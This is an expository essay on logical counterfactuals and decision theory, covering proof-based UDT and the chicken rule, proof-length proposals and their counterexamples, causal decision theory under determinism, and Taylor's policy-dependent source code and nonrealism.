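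When proof-based UDT evaluates itself, a proof that it won't take an action would lead it to take that action, so a sound system can't contain the proof. The procedure has no such protection when it evaluates the program that always returns Low. That program doesn't consult the procedure, so a proof that it won't return Med exists and doesn't change what it returns. Proof-based UDT therefore gets reliable counterfactuals about an agent that would make the spurious ones false by acting on them. This is awkward for a realist, because if there is a fact about what payoff Med would have produced, an onlooker should be able to get it right too.

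Soares and Fallenstein instead ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. They also doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterfactuals.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's chicken rule builds the protection in explicitly. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov says he worked it out in April 2011 in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's agent, which has an oracle for provability, uses the rule as its opening step:

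1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it. (If there is none for some action, give up.)
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves from the universe's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields $42. The two payoffs for one box contradict each other, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By step 1, the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, it can prove only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

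Slepnev valued the result because it gives "optimal" a clear meaning in a deterministic world. The agent takes whatever action its formal system proves to be best, if there is one, and the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". But the guarantee assumes that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself, so the agent cannot prove that none of its counterfactuals are spurious.

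Benson-Tilsen studied agents that record the first payoff they can prove from each action's list. Such an agent is guaranteed to choose well only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. He treats that ordering as a way of playing chicken with the universe, which he calls "the only way to win". Adding an imaginary payoff of infinity to the top of every list shows the connection. The agent can record infinity for an action only if PA proves that it doesn't take that action. It would then take an action that PA proves it doesn't take, because infinity beats every ordinary payoff. If PA is sound, this never happens, and the agent records only true payoffs.

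To see why other arrangements fail, let A be the action whose list starts with the lowest number. Suppose that the payoff of some other action, B, is really higher than that number but lower than the highest possible payoff. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take A, the agent would record the low number for A and something higher for B, so it wouldn't take A. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem one exists. The agent rejects A even if A is really better than B.

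The theorem depends on a tidy model:

- The payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it arrives at it.
- For every action, PA can prove the true payoff.
- The agent has an oracle that tells it whether any given sentence is provable in PA.
- The agent tests payoffs in a fixed order, and it knows the order.

"The only way" therefore means the only way to order the lists. The theorem covers only agents that use the material conditional. Benson-Tilsen mentions an easy alternative for his model. Since only the action matters, the agent could prove what payoff the universe gives other programs that take each action, without reasoning about its own output. He sets this aside because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves, and proofs about one's own output are closer to how such an agent would reason.

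Benson-Tilsen is also unhappy with the chicken rule. The agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", since the rule ensures that it can never prove which actions it will not take. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, taking any action that has probability zero, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. Still, he takes his result as a small piece of evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit its self-knowledge in this way.

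*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, a forum post, calls the rule a hack that removes one contradiction without defining counterfactuals. Its example is an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Choosing 10 would then mean picturing both numbers, and from that contradiction we can derive any payoff for choosing 10.

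This objection does not apply to Slepnev's agent, because the same facts also prove that the agent won't choose 10, and an agent with an oracle would know that and choose 10. It applies to an agent with a limited search, which might find the contradiction before it proved that it won't choose 10. It also applies to an onlooker reasoning about an agent that doesn't play chicken, where it is the same as the always-Low problem.

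One participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post at first thought the rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it forces the formal system to supply a consistent theory of the consequences of every action, but then withdrew the claim. We could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the formal system cannot understand, but that would require finding every instance of the agent in the world, which was the original problem. The discussion also distinguishes "fair" problems, in which the consequences of each action have easy proofs, from others. One participant wrote that they had "no foothold at all" on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' payoffs differ.

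### Do shorter proofs mark better counterfactuals?

The legitimate proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is a few lines long, while the spurious proof that it yields nothing goes through Löb's theorem. This difference suggests a test that onlookers could use as well as agents. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part outright. The reply was that someone could defeat the test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

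Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, later proposed a bolder version at a MIRI workshop. He conjectured that when "if P then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P then not Q", Q is what would really have happened if P had been true. The conjecture, which became known as the "trolljecture", was informal because "really" was undefined.

Sam Eisenstat refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent and universe are as follows.

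```
def A():
    found = (PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10")
    return 1 if found else 2

def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
```

PA is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 0":

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10". PA can also check that the search succeeds, so it proves "A = 1".
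3. PA is consistent, so it does not also prove "if A = 1 then U = 0". In other words, we can add "A = 1 and U is not 0" to PA without creating a contradiction.
4. That addition is exactly what line 1 supposed. So PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent.
5. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "if A = 1 then U = 0".

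The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA can't prove "if A = 1 then U is not 0", because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the search would succeed trivially and the agent would get 0. Garrabrant's test therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. If we limit the length of the agent's search, PA can prove both conditionals, but the misleading proof is still much shorter.

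The reasoning goes wrong at line 2 by inferring from the action that the proof search must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. In Pearl's graphs, an intervention prevents such inferences by cutting a node off from its causes. Eisenstat notes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of that cut for logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the idea. Its proposal adds the impossible assumption to the axioms and then compares the lengths of proofs. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from the enlarged axioms S. The value of φ is then

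ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

For example, if φ has a 100-line proof and its negation needs 900 lines, φ gets the value 0.9. This value serves as the probability that φ would hold if S did.

For Eisenstat's universe, S is PA plus "PA is consistent" plus "A = 1". These axioms contradict each other, but they prove "U = 10" almost immediately from the universe's code. A proof of "U = 0" is longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem. So "U = 10" gets the higher value, as it should.

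The measure has some sensible features. The further away the nearest contradiction is, the closer the values can come to 0 or 1, so we can say a good deal about how mathematics would look if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about how it would look if 1 + 1 were 3. For the program that always returns Low, where the contradiction is one step away, the measure would tell us little, which may be the right result for a rock. It fits the history of mathematics less well. Early set theory contained Russell's paradox, which has a short proof, but mathematicians reasoned with the theory mostly coherently before they noticed the paradox. The values also don't behave quite like probabilities. According to the post, the values of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" may add up to clearly more than the value of φ.

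Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a strengthened form of this version. It uses a sentence X of arithmetic that is unrelated to the agent and cannot be proved or refuted in fewer than L steps. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b always yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. There is no such proof, so the agent takes b. If it did take a, it must have found a short proof that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a yields 10. This argument is very short and also works when X is false, in which case a would have yielded 0.

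One participant in the discussion defended the verdict of 10, arguing that to ask what would happen if the agent took a is partly to ask about a world in which X had a short proof. The commenter admitted that this was the backward reasoning that had made the original conjecture fail, but argued that some of it seems necessary. If we can infer nothing from an agent's action about the mathematics behind it, we can't infer anything about another program that depends on the same mathematics. The prime number example raises the same difficulty. If we allow no inference from the action back to the mathematics, we lose the connection to similar programs, but if we allow too much, arithmetic becomes inconsistent whenever an agent changes its mind. According to a notice now at the top of the post, the revised conjecture fails too.

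### Later proposals

*Counterfactual Induction* also relies on proof length, which it builds into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but only by replacing ordinary probability distributions with a more general kind of "valuation".

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that logical counterfactuals depend on how close statements are to each other. If the assumption is closer to the conclusion than to the axioms, a reasoner will probably reach the conclusion before discovering that the assumption is impossible. This might explain why logical induction often gives sensible answers to such questions when run only briefly. The paper does not give a complete definition. It also allows that the conditional alone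 may not settle a unique answer, so one would have to know the context of the question. That is a considerable concession for a realist, and close to what Lewis said about Bizet and Verdi.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* presents a framework in which the agents that do well are those with good counterfactuals, so one could compare methods by their results. In *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the Amsterdam Colloquium, the philosopher Kocurek formulates CDT using the probability of a counterfactual, "if the agent did this, that would be so", and discusses FDT alongside it.

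Recognizing copies remains difficult. The forum post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* proposes to avoid impossible conditionals, but it runs into the question of which structures in the world compute a given function. In the discussion, the post's defender calls the question deep and does not claim to have solved it, but replies that an FDT agent would have to answer it too. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) do not need impossible worlds, because they revise their beliefs about which universe they are in.

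Soares and Fallenstein were unsure that the correct logical counterfactual could be found. They asked exactly which laws of logic would be broken if a deterministic program returned something other than what it returns, and how that would affect other logical statements, but said it was not clear that such questions are meaningful. They hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, would help, but no satisfactory theory existed when they wrote.

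They also considered what to do if nobody finds an answer before people can build AI systems more capable than humans. One could ask such a system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think. But the system would use whatever decision procedure it already had, and we would have to trust it to decide well. Settling for CDT would not be enough either, because someone would still have to say which part of the machine counts as its action.

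## What must differ for a determined agent to act differently?

A program that returns 10 cannot return 5 without a contradiction, whereas "Emmy takes the $5" is not contradictory by itself, even though she takes the $10. But if her world is deterministic, its state at any earlier time and the laws together imply that she takes the $10. To suppose that she takes the $5, we have to suppose that something about the past or the laws was different.

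### A broken law or a different past

Some ways of imagining a different action are useless to someone deciding. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* retells an example in which Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps back. "If Fred had jumped, he would have died" seems true. But a friend who knows that Fred wants to live might say that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from the action back to what would have led to it. It may also be true, but Fred would be foolish to jump because of it. Causal decision theory therefore keeps fixed whatever the action does not cause.

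Emmy's choice of note doesn't cause the distant past or the laws of nature, so CDT seems to require that we hold both fixed. But as Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), we can't do that and also vary her choice.

David Lewis kept the past and gave up the laws, but only at one point. In the closest worlds where Emmy takes the $5, everything happens as it actually did until a moment before she reaches for a note. Then there is a small miracle, a tiny event that violates the actual laws. Perhaps one neuron fires that did not actually fire. From then on the world obeys the laws again, and her hand goes to the $5. (Lewis denied that this gives anyone the power to break a law.)

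Dorr argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) that if Emmy had taken the $5, the laws of nature would have been the same and the past would have been different. History would have differed all the way back, though only very slightly until shortly before she chose. Some particles would always have been in slightly different places, but the room, the notes and Emmy's memories would have been much the same.

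Both accounts have an odd consequence. If Emmy had picked up the other note, the actual laws of physics would have been false on Lewis's account, and the universe would have begun differently on Dorr's. But neither consequence affects her decision, since on both accounts the $5 note is worth $5 and the $10 note is worth $10.

### Betting on the laws and on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets for which it does matter what we give up. Gallow adapts two of them in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2022). One is about the claim that nothing ever violates the laws, and the other is about the claim that the universe began in a particular state, c. An agent, Emmy, is certain of both claims, and in each case she must choose between bet a and bet b.

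| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

It seems obvious that she should take bet a both times. But suppose she values the bets on the laws with Lewis's counterfactuals.

- If she takes a, she gets $10. Had she taken b, there would have been a miracle, and b would have paid $11.
- If she takes b, she gets $1. Had she taken a, there would have been a miracle, and a would have paid nothing.

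Either way, b pays a dollar more than a, so CDT recommends b, and Emmy gets $1 when she could have been sure of $10. If she expects to take b, she believes that a would pay nothing, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing.

Lewis's counterfactuals cause no trouble in the bets on the past. On his account, the universe would have begun in state c whatever she did, so a is worth $10 and b is worth $1. Dorr's counterfactuals cause trouble in the bets on the past but not in those on the laws. They allow no miracles, so CDT recommends a when she bets on the laws. But on his account the universe would have begun differently if she had chosen differently, so CDT recommends b when she bets on the past.

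McNamara describes a simpler bet. You win $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept the bet, and you lose $1 if they don't. Anyone who accepts will win. But if an agent holds the past fixed when it evaluates the bet, the expected value of accepting, in dollars, is the probability that the past has determined it to accept minus the probability that it hasn't. An agent that gives itself a 30% chance of accepting calculates an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 dollars, so it declines.

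Ahmed's version of the bet on the past, in *Causal Decision Theory is False* (Ahmed, 2010), is harder to judge. Billy has a slip of paper that says the past state of the world was such as to make Suzie take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins her $10 if the slip is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Whatever the past was like, Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the slip is false and she loses $1, and if she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $1. Since Suzie believes in determinism, she knows this before she bets.

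This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature as a perfect predictor, and someone who takes both boxes there could say that Suzie should take Bet 1. Ahmed replies that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about the laws but not about the past, and thinks the wording misleads people. If the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, then she takes it, so it isn't clear that she has no control over whether the slip is true.

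### Why causal decision theory can't have both answers

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) proves that no theory of the usual form, whatever its account of counterfactuals, can get the laws right and still agree with those who take both boxes. The usual form covers any theory, evidential or causal, that values an action by its average payoff, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it takes that action.

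Suppose Emmy can raise her hand or keep it down. Let D say that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, which she thinks more likely than not. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, implies that she raises her hand. Write P(D; raise) for the probability of D on the supposition that she raises it. Elga uses two decisions:

- In the first, raising her hand pays 1 if D is true, and keeping it down pays 1 if D is false. She should surely raise it, which requires P(D; raise) > P(not D; down).
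- In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Since she cannot affect 1900, a causal decision theorist should say that she keeps it down, however large the prize. This requires P(H; raise) ≤ P(H; down).

If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. So

P(D; raise) ≤ P(H; raise) ≤ P(H; down) ≤ P(not D; down),

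which contradicts the requirement from the first decision.

EDT and the version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals give up the second answer, while the version that uses Lewis's gives up the first. Elga, a causal decision theorist, doesn't choose between the ways out and says he wishes he didn't have to.

### Replies from causal decision theorists

One reply is that these are not real decisions. The past and the laws rule out two of the four outcomes in Suzie's bets. If we cross out those two, she can only lose $1 or win $1, so CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed answers that CDT cannot cross them out, because it values an action by what would happen if the agent took it, even when the agent is certain that outcome won't happen. In a more careful version of the reply, which Elga reports, James Joyce argues that the usual argument for taking both boxes requires states of the world that don't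 depend on the action, and that the bet on the past has no such states.

Restricting CDT to agents whose actions are undetermined doesn't help either. Suppose that, by the laws of nature, some fact about the past has a 20% chance of holding if Suzie raises her hand and an 80% chance if she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 if it doesn't. Lowering it wins $1 if the fact holds and loses $3 if it doesn't. CDT recommends raising it, because that is $2 better whether or not the fact holds. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), and people who lower them win 20 cents.

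One could also keep Dorr's counterfactuals and accept the recommendations that follow from them when an agent cares about the past. Few people care what state the world was in at the start of 1900, so it may not matter much if the recommendations are strange for someone who does.

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren offer two solutions to the problem posed by the bet on the laws. We could change how we describe the bet, or we could allow impossible worlds, where the past and the laws could both stay the same while Emmy acts differently. The second solution would extend to ordinary physics the kind of impossible conditional that Soares and Fallenstein wanted for programs.

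McNamara instead argues that what to hold fixed depends on the context, as it does with Fred on the roof. Elga had mentioned this possibility, under which the agent would hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. He thought it would be hard to say in general whether to hold the laws or the past fixed, especially for decisions that combine the two bets.

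### Can we keep both the past and the laws?

Gallow thinks we can, even without impossible worlds. He wants all three of these to be true:

1. If Emmy had taken the $5, nothing would have violated the laws.
2. If Emmy had taken the $5, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If Emmy had taken the $5, something would have been different.

If the laws are deterministic, any two histories that begin the same way and never violate the laws are the same throughout. So claims 1 and 2 seem to imply that nothing would have been different, which contradicts claim 3. But Gallow rejects the rule behind this inference, which is that if Q and R would each have been true under the same supposition, anything they jointly imply would have been true as well.

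On his account, which uses Pearl's interventions, a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model makes it true when we set the action and recompute. One correct model has a variable for Emmy's choice and another for whether there is a miracle, with no arrow between them, so setting her choice to the $5 leaves "no miracle" in place. Another has variables for her choice and the initial state of the universe, and setting her choice leaves the initial state unchanged.

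But Gallow requires that every combination of a model's values be possible, which prevents us from treating "playing poker" as a cause of "playing cards". The same beginning, no miracle and the $5 are not possible together, so no correct model contains all three variables, and the theory doesn't determine whether the beginning and the laws would both have been the same. With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends a in both of Emmy's decisions.

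Gallow defends a similar failure to combine, using the example of a coin that you could flip but don't. You can't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails. But you can control whether it lands on neither side, because flipping it would make it land on one of them.

Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), raises eleven objections, several of them about the missing arrow between the choice and the miracle. Suppose Lewis is right about the closest worlds. Then there is a miracle in the closest worlds where Emmy takes the $5 and none in the actual world, where she takes the $10, so whether there is a miracle seems to depend on her choice. Gallow answers that we also have to look at other nearby ways of taking the $10, and that these contain miracles too. Schwarz replies that no world can be closer to the actual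 world than it is to itself, so Gallow must mean something unusual by "close". Gallow's reason for looking beyond the actual world is that otherwise the birth of Jesus would count as enough to guarantee the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, simply because both happened.

Schwarz also asks why two correct models of the same world can't be joined into a larger one. In reply, Gallow says that joining them would require new tools, which would be worth developing. But if someone did join them, setting Emmy's choice to the $5 in the larger model would have to change the initial state, produce a miracle or yield an impossible combination, which are the three results Gallow hoped to avoid.

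The same gap affects decisions. Gallow considers a bet on the single claim that there are no miracles and the universe began in state c, with the same payoffs as before. He says it is unclear which bet Emmy should take, because it is unclear which counterfactual is true. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept a deal on the laws and a deal on the past, but not a single deal that combines them. Gallow thinks this is a nice argument and is still undecided, but he returns to the coin example. If you have to flip the coin to place your bet, it may be reasonable to bet that it won't land heads, or to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither.

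### If the code had been different

A program's output follows logically from its code and input, and a miracle can break the laws of physics but not those of logic. A small miracle therefore does less to explain how a program could have acted differently than how Emmy could have. But the agent could have been a different program.

Jessica Taylor, who has also worked at MIRI, develops this idea with a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X, feeling that it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a logical counterfactual, a world in which A returns Y. Taylor doubts that there can be a good theory of such worlds, because reasoning about them eventually reaches a contradiction. She previously thought there was no fact about what would have happened, but came to prefer a view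 she calls policy-dependent source code.

On this view, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had some other code B, and it would have read B. The puzzle arose because the robot imagined changing its action while keeping what it had read. In the listing with the two notes, `what_if(5)` would describe a universe in which `agent` is a different program that returns 5.

Here, the code that the robot reads on its first day depends on its whole policy, including what it will do years later, whereas we usually assume that an agent's observations depend only on its past actions. The approach therefore fits UDT, which compares policies. According to Taylor, it also blocks the usual spurious proofs. A proof that A returns X no longer makes "the robot takes Y" contradictory, because a robot that took Y would not have code A. So the agent does not need the chicken rule.

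If the robot had read B, its programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to write it. Taylor expects this chain to lead back to different initial conditions, laws or random events, or to the robot being somewhere else in the world. This resembles Dorr's account, except that Dorr's alternative past looks almost the same as the actual past until shortly before the action, while Taylor's robot would have read different code long before.

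### Left and right

Demski objects that worlds so different from ours may be bad guides to action. Suppose an agent has repeatedly had to choose between a left and a right path, and the left has always yielded 10. Its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider worlds in which its code makes it go right despite that experience. Perhaps in those worlds the right path very rarely yields only 5 and is much more likely to yield 100. The agent would then go right in the real world and get 5. Demski would rather keep the code fixed and imagine that it ran differently.

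Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger. If an agent goes right when its idea of its goal favors going left, then either going right really is best for that goal, the agent is pursuing some other goal, or it isn't maximizing anything. A logical counterfactual requires the first explanation, which is the hardest to believe. Someone who intends to go right on the 100th turn should expect to learn that their code is not that of a pure optimizer.

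Demski then made the objection more specific with a program that has a built-in exception: after at least ten turns, it goes right if it has gone right at most a tenth of the time. Suppose a tenth of the worlds containing programs with exceptions like this one give far more reward than the real world ever could. An agent that has gone left more than 90% of the time may then be tempted to go right, because doing so would mean it was one of the lucky programs. It goes right until it has gone left less than 90% of the time, and the temptation passes until it builds up again, so the agent never learns simply to go left. Demski called this outcome "far from obvious" and said he was being loose about how such an agent would reason.

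Taylor granted that the alternative worlds might be weird in a way that causes problems, and compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion. In that problem, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT, since both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of what one does. This is a drawback, because intervention was supposed to prevent that kind of reasoning.

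Taylor said the theory was not yet well worked out, but thought it was more promising than logical counterfactuals, which face contradiction from the start. Demski found the idea more plausible than he had on first reading, but still expected it to fail because of the problem he had described.

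## Why think there is no fact about the untaken action?

Before Taylor favored policy-dependent source code, she thought that the robot's question about what it would have got by taking Y simply had no answer. Here is an argument for that view, applied to the program that takes the $10:

1. The world contains one history, in which the program takes the $10.
2. The program's code fixes what it returns.
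3. A world in which the same code returns 5 is contradictory, because there the code both does and does not return 10.
4. From a contradiction, everything follows. In such a world the program gets $5, gets nothing and gets a million dollars.
5. So nothing in the world favors one answer over another about what the $5 would have paid.

If there were a fact about what would happen if the program took the $5, we would expect to find it either in what actually happens or in logic. But the program never takes the $5 (line 1), and logic implies every answer about what would happen if it did (line 4).

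The argument also assumes that "if the program took the $5" means "if this very code returned 5". Taylor later dropped that assumption. On her newer view, the robot would have had different code if it had taken the $5, so she can accept the argument's first four lines and still have counterfactuals.

### Denying a premise

The second line is the obvious one to deny, since the world may not be deterministic. In a discussion with the forum writer Sergei Shmin, one critic argued that an undetermined event need not have happened, so things really could have gone otherwise. Taylor answers this kind of objection in *A philosophical kernel* (2025). We can treat all the randomness in the universe as a list of random numbers drawn in advance, as a programmer might for a simulation. Given that list, the agent's physical makeup and its inputs, only one action is possible. A commenter objected that this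 makes everything determined in the rewritten model but not in the original one. That objection may matter for people, but our program contains no randomness, and its output is a fact of arithmetic.

Line 3 is harder to deny for a program, but some have tried. We often think about things we know to be false without concluding that everything is true. A critic of Taylor took this to show that a counterfactual is consistent by itself and causes trouble only when we combine it with what actually happened, so we should reason about it in a sandbox that excludes what actually happened. This works for many suppositions, such as when we read a program's code and work out what it would return for an input it never receives. But Taylor replied that the sandbox can't exclude the program's actual output, because anyone who has the code in there can run it and get 10. The critic said Taylor was assuming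 determinism, perfect knowledge of the code and hypotheticals imagined in full detail. Taylor answered that those are the conditions under which people have the most reason to want logical counterfactuals.

Line 3 has no direct equivalent for Emmy. "Emmy takes the $5" contradicts the past and the laws only when they are taken together, and Lewis and Dorr each give up one of the two. So this form of the argument applies only to agents that we identify with their code.

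### Conditionals that go out of date

According to Taylor's nonrealism, there are only the sequences of actions an agent takes and observations it gets. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so several are possible from its point of view. It can use material conditionals to work out what payoff each action guarantees, then take the action with the best guarantee. Proof-based UDT does roughly this.

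These conditionals help only until the agent knows which action it will take. Suppose the agent proves "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10", and takes the $10. Later it works out that its code could only have returned 10. It can then prove that taking the $5 yields any payoff at all, because it can prove that it doesn't take the $5. The first conditional is still true, but being provable no longer distinguishes it from the others.

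Anyone with more computing power may be in this position from the start. Taylor calls the result a sort of relativism, because an action can be open from one perspective and settled from another. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another's action was good. For example, Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low. An onlooker who knows its code can't use these conditionals to show that Low was a mistake. Taylor considered this the main problem with nonrealism.

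One commenter denied that this was serious relativism, arguing that the agent that knows more is more right. But if we defer to the better-informed agent, we must accept that every untaken action would have paid any amount you like. To decide, an agent needs the conditionals it had before it gained that knowledge.

Demski thought material conditionals were the wrong tool for a nonrealist and preferred conditional probabilities. He also proposed testing whether a way of writing a conditional commits us to realism by asking whether it can still be true or false when its condition isn't met. Suppose an agent will see how a coin lands and then either pay or refuse, and the coin lands heads.

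- The material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" is automatically true.
- The probability that the agent pays, given tails, is undefined.
- If we write the agent as a function A of what it sees, "A(tails) = pay" is still either true or false.

Demski concluded that anyone who treats an agent as a function already believes in some counterfactuals. Taylor answered that what a program returns for a given input is a logical fact and does not require an impossible world. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. A nonrealist about untaken actions can therefore still believe there is a fact about what a program would do with an input it never receives.

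### Learning which world one lives in

Shmin, who posts as shminux, reaches a similar view from physics. In *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), he argues that physics does not allow agents to change the world merely by deciding to. On his view, when we seem to choose, we are learning which possible world we live in. He compares us to passengers in an invisible car who watch the landscape go by and believe they are driving.

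He lists the possible worlds, gives each a probability and a utility, and compares them. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has only two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer. In his version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, either both twins get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. He thinks a world in which they choose differently is no more possible than one in which 1 = 2, so he dismisses the stipulation that their decisions are causally independent as "meaningless verbal fluff".

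The method also gives a sensible answer about the cosmic ray that makes an agent take the wrong note and costs it $1,000 in hospital. Shmin sorts the worlds by which note the agent tries to take. If the ray strikes with probability p, the expected payoffs are

- trying for the $100: 100(1 − p) + (1 − 1,000)p = 100 − 1,099p
- trying for the $1: 1(1 − p) + (100 − 1,000)p = 1 − 901p

Trying for the $100 is better whenever p is below one half. EDT went wrong because it grouped the worlds by which note the agent ended up with, which put the $100 with the hospital.

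Taylor asked Shmin how to know which worlds to put on the list, and said that a solution would be very useful for decision theory. For the two notes, the list should contain a world where the program takes the $5 and gets $5, but none where it takes the $5 and gets nothing. If the program will take the $10, both worlds are impossible. Including only the first therefore means already deciding what would happen if the program took the $5, which is what `what_if` was supposed to compute.

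Shmin replied that he was only observing which possible worlds have what utility, not proposing a decision theory. He thinks possible worlds are in the observer's mind, so he sees no special difficulty in imagining one where 1 + 1 = 3. Taylor pointed out that the answers then depend on the order in which we reason. We can derive 2 = 1 + 1 = 3, but also 2 = (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. She suspected that logic is the wrong setting for such suppositions.

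### Three strengths of the claim

Nonrealists do not all deny the same thing. The counterfactual "if the vase had not broken, the floor would have stayed dry" supposes something that could have happened without contradiction, whereas "if this code had returned 5, it would have got $5" supposes something that could not.

| Claim | The vase | The code |
|---|---|---|
| There are no counterfactual facts at all | No fact | No fact |
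| There are none with impossible antecedents ("if" clauses) | There can be a fact | No fact |
| There are facts only relative to a model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The argument at the start of this section supports at most the claim about impossible antecedents, because it relies on a contradiction. Taylor held that claim when she favored policy-dependent source code. She wanted to be a nonrealist about logical counterfactuals but a realist about some others.

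By the time of *A philosophical kernel*, she was exploring the view that there are no counterfactual facts at all. In her argument, she tries to assume as few kinds of things as possible while still agreeing with established science. Counterfactuals about causes seem to require violations of physical law, and nobody can observe a universe in which the laws fail, so no experiment can settle them. She thinks Pearl's graphs don't help, because several graphs can fit the same probabilities, and she sees no need for a further fact about which is right. We can still ask what would follow from the same laws and a different initial state, but she regards that as a question in mathematics.

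Taylor considers explaining how an agent could have acted otherwise by imagining a change to its inputs, the random numbers, the laws or its physical makeup. She calls all of these "somewhat dubious", even though the last is close to her own earlier proposal. This leaves her to choose between EDT, which she doubts, and the claim that there is in general no fact about which action by a fixed agent best achieves a goal. We could still predict that people with certain decision-making habits will succeed in business more often than others, but she does not assume that such predictions can be turned into advice for the person deciding.

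This argument shows at most that we can describe and predict the world without counterfactuals. An agent that has to fill in `what_if` needs more than that. Taylor presents her view as a baseline that others could add to, and says it could be wrong in detail.

The claim that counterfactual facts are relative to a model is the mildest of the three. On this view, an agent can still use counterfactuals freely, but they would be neither true nor false if nobody had a model.

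### What philosophers make of impossible antecedents

On Lewis and Stalnaker's standard theory, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. If the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the counterfactual is vacuously true, just as "all unicorns are asleep" is true because there are no unicorns. Philosophers call this view vacuism. Since the code could not have returned 5, it is then true that it would have got $5 if it had, and also true that it would have got nothing. Lewis imagined someone shrugging at such a supposition and saying that "anything you like would be true!"

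In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson introduces the issue with the sentences "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave just as they do," which sound incompatible. But whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish, and both sentences are true on the standard theory, which Williamson defends.

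Vacuists and nonrealists disagree about whether these conditionals are true, but neither view helps the agent, because a `what_if` that can return any number for the $5 is no more useful than one that returns nothing.

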